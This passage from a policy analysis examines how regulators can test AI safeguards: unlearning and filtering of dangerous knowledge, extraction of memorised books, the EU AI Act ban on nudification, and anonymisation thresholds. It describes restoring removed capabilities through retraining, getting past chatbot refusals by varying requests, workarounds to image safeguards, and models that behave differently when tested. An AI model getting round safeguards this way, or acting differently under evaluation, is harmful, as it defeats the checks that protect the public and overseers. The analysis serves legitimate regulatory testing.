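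Filtering also appears to work better for some capabilities than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and warns of high costs and filtering errors.

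Smaller experiments suggest that developers can improve on this. Rathi and Radford filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical exams and lost little ability in other subjects. Restoring the medical knowledge took about 13 times as much text as it did after RMU. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

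In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and ran gradient ascent on some of them at intervals throughout pretraining. They measured how much medical text each model had to train on to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, one with filtering followed by the unlearning method RMU needed 0.15 million, and one with filtering and gradient ascent needed 2.09 million. That is about twenty times as much as with filtering alone, but an attacker would still need only something like 15 or 20 books instead of one.

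Another approach confines the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so the developer can delete that part. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), restoring the knowledge took as many steps of further training after this deletion as after strict filtering. The developer can also keep a complete version of the model for trusted users.

### How long the protection lasts

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a successor to *Deep Ignorance*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The team left viral proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. For other proteins, an equivalence test showed that any change in the models' predictions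 was within a small margin. But further training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. The most expensive recovery they measured cost $47 to $79 in computing.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable text and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that obtaining the text could be the real obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Computing costs are a good guide to an attacker's total effort only when the material is easy to obtain.

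In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether the original experiment measured the effect of filtering. The same model can be written with many different sets of parameters, which all give identical answers but learn at different speeds. How quickly a model relearns something therefore depends on which set of parameters it uses as well as on the information it contains. They also constructed a simple model that contained no information about the correct answers but learned them in a single step.

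They then tested the published *Deep Ignorance* models. After the same amount of further training, the unfiltered model answered 60.0% of unseen questions correctly and the filtered one 45.3%. But the unfiltered model reached only 42.7% when they first changed the form of its parameters without changing any of its answers. Changing the form of the filtered model's parameters in the opposite direction made it learn faster. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to further training by itself.

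That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from three runs per model and 293 training steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study. The narrower finding matters more to a drafter. A developer could, with little effort, make an untouched model look hard to retrain, and a tester who used only one standard training method would pass it.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model can score 25% on WMDP, the level expected by chance, because it no longer knows the answers, because it has become worse at everything, including understanding the questions, or because its knowledge is hidden rather than removed. *SAUL* (2026) compares unlearning methods tuned to score almost identically on WMDP, all near chance. The resulting models ranged from 41.4% to 54.2% on a test of general knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) finds that two aggressive methods brought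 WMDP scores close to chance but also substantially damaged general knowledge, and concludes that a low WMDP score alone is insufficient evidence of selective forgetting.

Hidden knowledge is more dangerous because the general scores look normal too. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects the model's internal activity while it answers. This lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while general knowledge fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. The method doesn't change the model's parameters, so anyone who ran the model without the redirection would have the capability back, even though it looks removed on those two scores.

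The number of questions also matters. Suppose a model knows one answer in 15 and guesses the rest, so that it scores 30% on average. On a test of 100 questions, a model that guessed every answer would usually score between 17% and 33%, so the tester couldn't tell the two apart. On the 868-question multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used, the guessing model would usually score between 22% and 28%, so the tester would usually notice the difference.

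A longer test doesn't help if the tester asks in only one way. Testers can also show the model worked examples, search for wording that gets round its defences, supply documents or train it further, and each method may reveal a capability that plain questions missed. Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. The upper confidence bound from a clean test therefore applies only to the methods the tester used.

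### The case for unlearning under the AI Act

Marino and colleagues nevertheless argue that unlearning could help companies comply with the AI Act. They identify six uses: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks that extract confidential data, undoing the effects of deliberately corrupted data, limiting harmful output, and complying with copyright law. The Act's wording supports their argument for several of these uses, because it requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and an acceptable remaining risk. A provider that unlearns mislabelled medical records can therefore measure whether the system has become accurate enough, without having to prove that every trace of the records is gone.

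The same paper lists serious technical gaps. A developer must first find the data responsible for the problem, which can be difficult, and some studies suggest that removing only part of it can make matters worse. For large models, it is impractical to measure directly how close the unlearned model is to a retrained one. Removing some people's data can expose information about others, and malicious users could submit false deletion requests. The conference version, *Position*, is more guarded about unlearning, referring to its potential for compliance "or, in many cases, lack thereof".

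The case is therefore strongest where a provider can measure the desired outcome directly, as with accuracy. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because the outcome that matters is what a determined attacker could get from the model.

### What the rule has to state

A rule such as "The model must not be able to help anyone make a toxic molecule" can be tested only after its drafter specifies the tasks, the question format and how to score the answers. The test should also include related tasks that the model must still perform, such as ordinary biology, so that a developer can't pass by damaging the whole model. The regulator needs to keep some questions secret, because a developer could train a model to fail the public ones.

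The rule also needs a reference model trained without the capability. Anyone with enough material can teach a capability to a model that never had it, so its return after further training doesn't prove that the developer failed to remove it. The rule should instead compare how quickly the two models gain the capability. If the developer's model regains it with a tenth of the training that the reference model needs to acquire it, the developer has probably only hidden it. Training a full-sized reference model may be too expensive, but results from smaller ones may not hold at full size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training, as a share of pretraining, to regain a capability, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

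The rule should set limits on the tester's attempts, computing, training material and access to documents, because changing these limits can change the verdict. Glarou and Jaggi provide a usable pattern. They fixed a level of performance to regain, chose the training settings that reached it fastest, and reported how much text was required. Given the findings of Rosati and colleagues, the tester should also be free to change the form of the parameters before training. The limit on computing should be in units of computation, because a limit in dollars would permit more training as computing became cheaper.

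Finally, the rule must specify whether it covers models with public parameters (weights). If a company keeps the parameters on its own servers, it can filter requests, monitor users and withdraw the model. The tester then needs only the access that a customer or a plausible intruder would have, and strong refusals combined with filters might be enough. Once a company publishes the parameters, attackers can remove any filter and train the model as much as they can afford. None of the methods described here has been shown to prevent attackers from restoring a capability under those conditions if they have suitable training material. A legislator who considers a capability too dangerous to release would therefore have to restrict publication, because requiring companies to remove the capability would in practice only make it harder to restore.

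## Keeping prohibited or protected content out of a model's output

A content rule concerns what a model produces, whether or not anyone can remove the underlying knowledge. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the two newest prohibitions of this kind to the AI Act, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. One bans AI systems that generate or alter intimate images, video or audio of people without their consent. The other bans systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

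### How the ban acquired a safety test

The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. Spain suggested one to the other governments, whose reactions appear in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Belgium supported the aim but didn't want it to delay the rest of the law, Slovenia warned against duplicating existing legislation, and Finland opposed adding new prohibitions at that stage. Ireland was in favour, provided the ban was drafted carefully to avoid unintended consequences.

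The Council and the Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions in March 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council focused on child sexual abuse material and "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs, while the Parliament focused on intimate content made without consent. Neither focus settles how to treat a general image generator that wasn't built to make such content but that some users can get to produce it. A ban limited to nudifier apps would miss that generator, while a ban on every system capable of such output might cover most image generators on the market. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but asked that it be designed to leave legitimate uses alone.

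In May, negotiators provisionally agreed to make the legality of a general system depend on its safeguards. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers can't enforce human behaviour and were therefore "going against the technology itself". According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the text Parliament adopted in June bars these systems from the market unless they have adequate technical safeguards. Cuatrecasas notes that the final version describes the triggering circumstances in more detail than either of the March positions.

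### What a provider has to get wrong

The AI Act treats the provider, which puts a system on the market, differently from the deployer, which uses it. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so producing an image by accident doesn't break it. A provider can break the rule in either of two ways. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes both in full.

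A provider breaks the rule if the prohibited output is the system's intended purpose. An authority can establish that purpose from the system's design and advertising, without measuring a failure rate. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported the day after the ban began that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. The obstacle to enforcement is reaching the operators, since little testing is needed when a site advertises that it undresses people.

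A general system breaks the rule only if it meets two conditions. First, its design, training or features must make the prohibited output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, it must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output and correct observed or reported misuse. One illegal image therefore doesn't prove a violation, and a system that can't produce such images doesn't break the rule by having weak safeguards.

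### How often is "reproducible"?

The Act does not specify a frequency. Scientists call a result reproducible if others get it by following the same steps, but an image generator's output is partly random, so the same steps may produce different images.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version, and the generator complies once in ten attempts. If "reproducible" meant "on most attempts", the ban would not cover this generator, although a user who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding. If it meant "more than once, given enough attempts", almost any output would qualify, even one that appears once in a million attempts.

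A definition based on effort avoids both results. A drafter could call an output reproducible if someone making 20 attempts has at least an even chance of obtaining it. If the attempts are independent, this means a rate of at least 3.4% per attempt, because 1 − 0.5<sup>1/20</sup> is 0.034. The number 20 is only an example, but a legislator can reason about how many times an ordinary user would try.

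An investigator can also use the definition to work out how much evidence to collect. A single screenshot shows only that the output is possible. Five illegal images in 100 attempts show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is above about 2%, which isn't enough under this definition, but eight would be. The investigator should also use photographs of several people, since a generator that produces illegal images of one person may refuse to do so for others.

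None of this is settled law. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't cover these bans, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the earlier guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

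### What shows that a safeguard is adequate

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. The European Parliament and Council use more cautious wording in recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, which treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of prohibited material. A recital can guide the reading of an article but can't override it. Still, the recital's standard is the only one that a provider of a general image generator could hope to show it meets using test results.

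The state-of-the-art standard compares a provider's measures with what other companies do. The recital lists candidate measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. An auditor can check whether a provider uses such measures, but that doesn't show how well they work. The word "demonstrably" prevents a provider from relying on a weak industry standard.

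The provider can demonstrate a reduction by sending the same requests to the system with its safeguards off and then on. Suppose the unprotected system produces prohibited images in 40 of 100 attempts, and the protected one produces none in 300. The safeguards have then reduced the rate from around 40% to a level that is, with 95% confidence, below 1%. This is a large improvement, but if users make 100,000 such attempts a month, the result is still compatible with nearly 1,000 prohibited images a month. The Act doesn't specify how much reduction is sufficient, whereas China sets numerical pass marks for generative AI services.

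The kinds of requests in the test matter as much as their number. The recital covers foreseeable ways around the safeguards, so a test made up only of blunt requests would be inadequate. It should include the workarounds already circulating among users, such as euphemisms, other languages, small changes to the photograph, or a series of edits that each look harmless.

It is also unclear what counts as "significant" technical modification, which is important for models whose parameters anyone can download. Someone may already have published a version retrained to remove the safeguards, and a user could install it in a few minutes. A drafter who wants to exclude only expert tampering should define "significant" by the skill, time and computing the user needs, and say whether installing a ready-made version counts.

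The duty to correct misuse is easier to verify. If a user reports a workaround, the regulator can record how long the provider takes to respond, then try the workaround again, with variations, to see if it still works. Published models are hard to correct, so under the recital, what is reasonable depends partly on the release strategy. This is realistic, but it makes the duty weakest for the systems that are hardest to correct.

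### Testing without making illegal material

Testing whether a system generates prohibited images can produce those images. If a system fails once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 3,000 attempts will produce about three illegal images. Running more attempts makes a clean result more convincing, but it also produces more illegal material if the system fails.

Testers can lawfully avoid this problem for intimate images of adults. The ban doesn't cover images made with the person's explicit consent or images that depict no identifiable person, so testers can use photographs of consenting volunteers or invented faces. Neither is a perfect substitute, because a generator may have been trained on thousands of pictures of a particular celebrity, and its safeguards may detect famous names but not a volunteer's.

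Consent is no defence for child sexual abuse material. Under Recital 13, the AI Act's ban shouldn't prevent testers from probing a system for compliance where national law provides a "without right" defence, which exempts people with a legitimate reason to handle the material. The exemption depends on each country's criminal law, so a test that is lawful in one member state could be an offence in another. The legal risk is growing, because EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in June 2026 to extend child abuse offences to AI-generated material, as reported in MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes* (2026).

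A test plan can limit how much prohibited content the test itself produces. If the pass mark is zero failures, the tester can stop at the first one. The tester can also halt the system before it creates an image and count how many requests got past the filter on incoming text. Some of those requests would have produced something harmless, so the count overstates the failure rate and errs on the side of protecting the public. But this method can't test a filter on finished images. For that, the rule would need to authorise a body to run the test on behalf of all providers, with protection from criminal liability and secure handling of whatever the systems produce.

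### Memorisation is a matter of probability

Copyright law raises the same question of how often a model produces protected content, and researchers have a precise answer. A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it from its parameters alone. Because the output is random, memorisation comes in degrees, and the model may produce a given passage once in ten tries or once in a million.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so small differences per token become large over a paragraph. The table assumes a passage of 50 tokens, roughly 35 to 40 English words, in which every token has the same probability.

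| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole passage | Attempts for an even chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 1 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 9 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 134 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | about 49,000 |

Older studies usually gave the model the start of a passage, took the most likely token at each step, and recorded whether the continuation matched the original. This yes-or-no test can miss passages that the model still produces regularly when it samples tokens at random.

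Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction*, replaced the yes or no with two numbers. A passage is (*n*, *p*)-extractable if someone who gives the model the start of it, and asks for a continuation *n* times, has a probability of at least *p* of getting the exact text at least once. If the model produces the text with probability *q* on each attempt, the condition is:

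1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ *p*.

Extracting a passage with 95% probability takes 29 attempts if the model outputs it once in ten tries on average, and about three million if it outputs it once in a million. A rule could therefore forbid a service from having a 95% or greater chance of reproducing any listed passage within 1,000 attempts, which limits the rate to about 0.3% per attempt. The AI Act uses the word "reproducible" without a definition of this kind.

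A tester who has the model's parameters can calculate the probability of an exact passage instead of estimating it from 1,000 attempts. The tester runs the passage through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. The result has no sampling error, so it needs no confidence bound. This works because the tester is checking for one known text, which isn't true of a test for harmful answers in general. If the rule also covers near-copies, the result is only a lower bound on the chance of a recognisable copy, because each altered version has its own probability.

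### How much of a book comes out

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. They split each book into overlapping 100-token passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability above 50% covered 42% of the first Harry Potter book. Reaching 50% on a passage requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each correct token, so coincidence isn't a plausible explanation.

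The result varied greatly from book to book and from model to model. For Llama 1 65B, an earlier Meta model of similar size, the figure for the same book was 4.4%. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13%. An average over many books would therefore be of little use in judging a particular author's claim, just as an average leak rate is of little use in judging whether one patient's records are safe.

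These figures describe what someone can extract from a model with public parameters by supplying 50 tokens of the book at a time. Commercial chatbots add refusals and filters. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such services from 2025. They gave each the opening of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word blocks.

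Researchers recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 by asking the models to continue the text, without trying to get around their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused until the researchers had tried many random variations of the request, then reproduced 95.8%. GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many variations and soon stopped, after reproducing 4%. The researchers used different settings for each service, so the percentages aren't a ranking. The results do show that an initial refusal is poor evidence of how a service will respond after many attempts.

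### Does the model contain a copy?

In November 2025, two European courts considered whether a model's parameters can themselves be an unlawful copy. The Munich Regional Court held that they can, in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had shown that simple requests made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training data and only reflect what they learned from the whole training set. The court found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the models contained the lyrics, even though they existed only as probabilities spread over the parameters. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the users had asked plain questions and had not steered the model towards the text.

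A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training and output. Its remaining argument was that the model was an "infringing copy" which Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of parameters, could be an infringing copy. But she held that a model which doesn't store or reproduce the works is not one, even if training it involved copying them.

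The rulings differ less than the headlines suggested, because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had evidence that the model output particular lyrics. The London court had no such evidence about the photographs at issue and proceeded on the basis that the model did not store them. That is true of most training images, but not all. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took 350,000 of the most frequently duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption. They found near-copies of 109 images, or about 0.03%. If Getty had owned one of those 109, the factual basis of the argument would have been different.

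Neither court set a threshold. The Munich reasoning applies easily to lyrics that appear in response to a simple question, but it leaves open whether a model contains a passage that emerges once in a million attempts. At some point, a person who keeps prompting and selects from the results contributes more of the text than the model does. Both rulings come from courts of first instance, so a drafter should check for appeals before relying on either.

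### What a tester can check at each stage

A developer can keep content out of a model's output by filtering the training data, changing the model, or filtering what the model produces, and each method leaves different evidence.

An auditor can search training data for a listed book or image and check whether a filter removed every exact match. But passages from a famous book survive in quotations, reviews and fan sites after the developer deletes the book itself. Removing repeated copies helps considerably. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated sequences about 1,000 times as often when they occurred ten times in the training data as when they occurred once. For intimate images, a clean dataset gives less assurance, because a generator that has learned what naked bodies look like can add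 a face that the user uploads.

If a developer changes the model through refusal training or unlearning, the model itself needs to be tested. For a passage the rule lists, the tester can calculate the model's probability of producing it before and after the change, which is as close to a direct measurement as this field offers. For images, and for text the rule describes only in general terms, the tester has to count failures instead.

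Output filters permit the strongest guarantee, but also the most misleading one. A program can compare every answer with an index of protected texts and block any run of, say, 30 matching words. If the index is complete and the program works, the service will never output such a run, and an auditor can confirm this by inspecting the code. This is a rare case in which a developer can prove that it complies with an absolute duty. But the duty covers only exact matches. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) showed that even a perfect filter of this kind let through memorised text with small changes in spelling, spacing or capital letters.

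A filter for intimate images can't work by exact matching, so it relies on a classifier, which will miss some prohibited images and block some lawful ones. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 would produce prohibited images, and its filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of everything else. On an average day, it lets one prohibited image through and blocks about 10,000 lawful requests. A provider that reports only the 99% figure omits the wrongly blocked requests, which are most of what its users will notice. Users' complaints about them create pressure to loosen the filter.

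Combining safeguards helps, but a tester has to measure how often they fail together. If a model complies with 1% of prohibited requests and a filter misses 1% of prohibited images, multiplying the rates suggests that one prohibited request in 10,000 will produce an image that gets through. That estimate is right only if the filter also misses 1% of the prohibited images the model produces. Someone trying to get prohibited images will look for requests that defeat both safeguards, and asking for an unusual style of picture might work.

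Which measure is enough also depends on whether the law prohibits only the output or also the copy stored in the model. A reliable output filter could satisfy a rule about what users receive. But if other courts follow the Munich ruling, an unlawful copy in the parameters would still be a violation, because a filter doesn't remove the lyrics from the model. A rule that says only that a model "must not reproduce" protected works leaves a court to decide whether the developer has to change the model or only block its answers.

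## Setting an acceptable level of remaining risk: the record of de-identification rules

After deciding what to measure, a drafter must still set a limit on the remaining risk, which is the probability of the forbidden outcome after the developer has taken every precaution. Privacy law has dealt with this problem for more than twenty years, because hospitals and companies want to share records about people without revealing whom each record describes. To de-identify data, an organisation removes or blurs details until nobody can readily connect a record to a person. Privacy law then largely stops applying to the data, so whoever sets the limit also decides how much risk people must bear without the law's protection.

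### A list or an expert

In the United States, the privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal law on health records, gives hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify data. The first, safe harbor, requires a hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, photographs of faces, and any date about the patient more precise than a year. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a postcode only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

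The second way is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even if the recipient combines the data with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the analysis. The US health department declines to quantify "very small" in its guidance.

Safe harbor is essentially a process duty, and an auditor can check most of it by looking at a file's columns. Expert determination is an outcome duty that can take account of an unusual dataset, but two experts may disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

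Where the law gave no number, institutions set their own. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, doesn't let researchers publish a table cell that counts between one and ten patients, so the smallest group a reader can see has 11 people. If a hospital applied the same minimum to individual records, someone who knew a neighbour was in a group of 11 would have a one in 11 chance, about 9%, of picking the neighbour's record.

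### How often re-identification succeeds

Kwok and Lafky (2011), in *Harder Than You Think*, tested the safe harbor list by trying to match about 15,000 patient records with a commercial database of named people. They correctly identified two patients, or 0.013%. With two correct matches, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 6.3/*n*, or 0.042%. In a national collection of 100 million records, the measured rate would mean about 13,000 identifiable patients, and the upper bound about 42,000.

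Other attacks have succeeded far more often. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, pooled 14 published attacks and found an average success rate of about 26%, with a confidence interval from roughly 5% to 48%. Most were small attacks on data that had not been de-identified to a recognised standard. The review is therefore weak evidence against safe harbor, but it shows that the success rate on one dataset is a poor guide to the rate on another.

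A fixed list is weakest when the identifying information comes from outside the data. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users. It replaced each username with a number but used the same number for all of a user's searches. One user had searched for numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a named housing development, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries from EU rivals'* (2026). *New York Times* reporters used her searches to identify her, and she confirmed that they were hers.

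AOL had removed the obvious identifier, and no single search named the user. But together, her searches described her well enough that a stranger could find her by learning who lived in the area. A rule that lists identifying details has to specify them in advance, but which details identify someone depends on what else an attacker can look up. HIPAA's "actual knowledge" condition helps only if the hospital already knows about the outside source.

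### What "insignificant" means in the EU

European law uses an outcome test, under which data is anonymous if nobody can identify the people in it by means "reasonably likely to be used". The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that a means may not count if the likelihood of identification is in reality insignificant, because identification would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or break the law.

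The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies this standard to AI models. It requires two likelihoods to be insignificant: that someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone obtains such data by querying the model, even by accident. Both requirements apply to "any data subject", so a model that protects nearly all patients still fails if it has memorised one patient's history.

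Regulators must also consider people who were never meant to have the model. They may demand more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. The evidence needed to show the same remaining risk can therefore depend on who might attack the model and how.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board adopted in July as a draft for consultation, break the assessment into three criteria:

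- **No Record Isolation:** no record contains a combination of details unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect a record with other data about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to deduce something specific and meaningful about a person that general knowledge would not have revealed.

Data that meets all three is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate whether the failure lets someone single out a person.

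The third criterion requires a way to separate what a dataset reveals about one person from what it reveals about people in general. Suppose an employer uses a hospital's supposedly anonymous data to infer that a worker who smokes heavily has lung disease. Ideally, the assessor traces how the employer reached that conclusion. If that is too opaque, the assessor can remove the worker's record from a copy of the data and check whether the inference still works. If it does, the employer has learned something about smokers, and the inference doesn't count against the hospital. If it works only when her record is included, the data relates to her.

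This is the same comparison as between an unlearned model and a reference model. It is fairly easy for a table of records, because an assessor can delete a row and repeat the anonymisation, but a large AI model has to be retrained.

The answer may also be a matter of degree, since her record might raise the employer's estimate from 30% to 32% or to 95%. In a footnote, the EDPB asks whether the data leads to a "significantly different" belief that someone could act on. A drafter who wants two assessors to reach the same verdict would have to specify how large a change counts as significant.

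### One success can be enough

The EDPB advises that an attack can succeed even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset, and that a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If some people remain identifiable and the organisation doesn't handle their records separately, it must treat the entire dataset as personal data.

However, an attack counts only if the attacker can tell when it has worked. In the EDPB's example, someone infers every employee's salary in a big organisation but gets only one right and can't tell which. Nobody can act on that result, so it doesn't violate the No Inference criterion.

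A rule therefore has to distinguish the number of correct guesses from the attacker's confidence in any one of them. If a dataset has a million records in groups of 11, and an attacker guesses which record belongs to each person, each guess has about a 9% chance of being right, and about 91,000 will be. In another dataset, the attacker might be able to identify exactly one person, with certainty. Under a limit on the average success rate, the first dataset would count as far more dangerous. Under the EDPB's approach, the second clearly fails, but the first might pass if 9% confidence isn't enough to treat anyone differently.

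The EDPB expresses the required confidence in words. The result must be "sufficiently close" and the attacker's confidence "sufficiently high" for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently. This wording lets the required confidence vary with context. A confidence of 9% would rarely matter for a person's favourite colour, but it might be enough for a blackmailer to approach 11 people about a medical condition.

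An organisation can also choose which kind of mistake to risk. It can assess what each likely holder of the data could do, but it may overlook a holder and wrongly declare the data anonymous (a false pass). Or it can skip that assessment and assume that someone will have whatever access and information an attack needs. This avoids many false passes but causes more false fails, in which the organisation treats anonymous data as personal.

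The EDPB recommends "adequate safety margins" for the first kind of assessment because attackers improve. A leak elsewhere may give someone the missing piece of information, and the board expects AI agents to make attacks quicker and cheaper. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again and its holder becomes accountable for it. A drafter could turn this advice into a number by setting the pass mark below the accepted risk. For example, a rule that accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 might require a test result that supports 1 in 10,000, although this would take about ten times as many clean trials.

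### Google's search data: choosing the numbers

In 2026 the European Commission had to choose actual thresholds. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to share data about searches, results and clicks with rival search engines. Google must first anonymise the searchers' personal data. If someone searches for a footballer, his name may stay in the data, and the GDPR still protects him, but nobody should be able to tell who searched for him.

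Both Google and the Commission used minimum group sizes, the idea behind k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if each person's identifying details are the same as those of at least *k* − 1 others. An attacker who knows only those details has at most a 2% chance of picking the right record if *k* is 50, and at most a 0.1% chance if *k* is 1,000. The guarantee covers only the details that the rule treats as identifying, and it doesn't protect sensitive information that is the same for everyone in the group.

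Under Google's original method, a query entered the dataset only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This protected users well, but according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, it removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. PPC Land explains that the loss was so large because 80% to 90% of the different queries typed over 13 months come from only one user each. Only one company licensed the data, and it took a small sample.

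Google's rivals need rare queries most. A small search engine already sees many queries about tomorrow's weather, but it has little to learn from when someone types an unusual request. Ted, a privacy specialist whom the Commission paid to help design its method, notes in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* that 15% of the queries Google sees each day are new.

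The Commission kept a threshold for query text but changed what it counts. Google must split each query into names, addresses, phone numbers and single words, and keep the query only if more than 50 users have searched for each part. A separate threshold covers the user's region, device type and language.

| Rule | What enough users must share | Minimum number of users | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
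| Google's original rule | The exact text of the query | 30 | Removes 90–100% of unique queries |
| Commission's rule for query text | Each name, number or word in the query | More than 50 | Removes 10–20% of unique queries |
| Commission's rule for user details | Region, device type and language | 50 in the draft, 1,000 in the final version | Replaces the region with the country, or removes the query |

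The Commission sets a higher minimum number of users for query text than Google does, yet its rule keeps far more of the data. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* gives the example "best climbing gym Vienna 2026". Google's rule might discard this query because few people have typed those exact words, while the Commission's rule could keep it because many people have searched for each part. The minimum has a clear meaning only if the rule also specifies what the users must have in common.

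The change also weakens privacy. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out that a query made entirely of common words can still be unique in the world. Google raised the same objection. A user might combine a common job, a common illness and a small town in a query that fits only one person, even though each word would pass the test.

### What each restriction costs

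Breaking up search histories does the most to protect users. Google removes account names, device numbers and exact times, then delivers the searches in random order, so that a recipient can't assemble the kind of profile that exposed the AOL user. Exact times matter because an attacker can match them with another record of the same person's activity. According to Wolters Kluwer, researchers identified people in Netflix's supposedly anonymous film ratings by comparing the dates with those of public ratings on IMDb.

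The drawback is that rivals can no longer see how people refine a search. The Commission restores a little of this information by letting Google group up to three related queries, such as "grand prix" followed by "grand prix attack". Ted argues that this adds almost no risk, because the last query in a group usually contains everything the earlier ones revealed.

The threshold of 50 for each part of a query is meant to remove secrets such as passwords and parcel-tracking numbers, but it also removes harmless typing errors. Doubling it to 100 would remove fewer than ten additional percentage points of unique queries, according to a footnote in the decision that PPC Land describes. The original rule removes between 10% and 20%, so the extra protection could increase the number of lost queries by anywhere from a negligible amount to nearly 100%.

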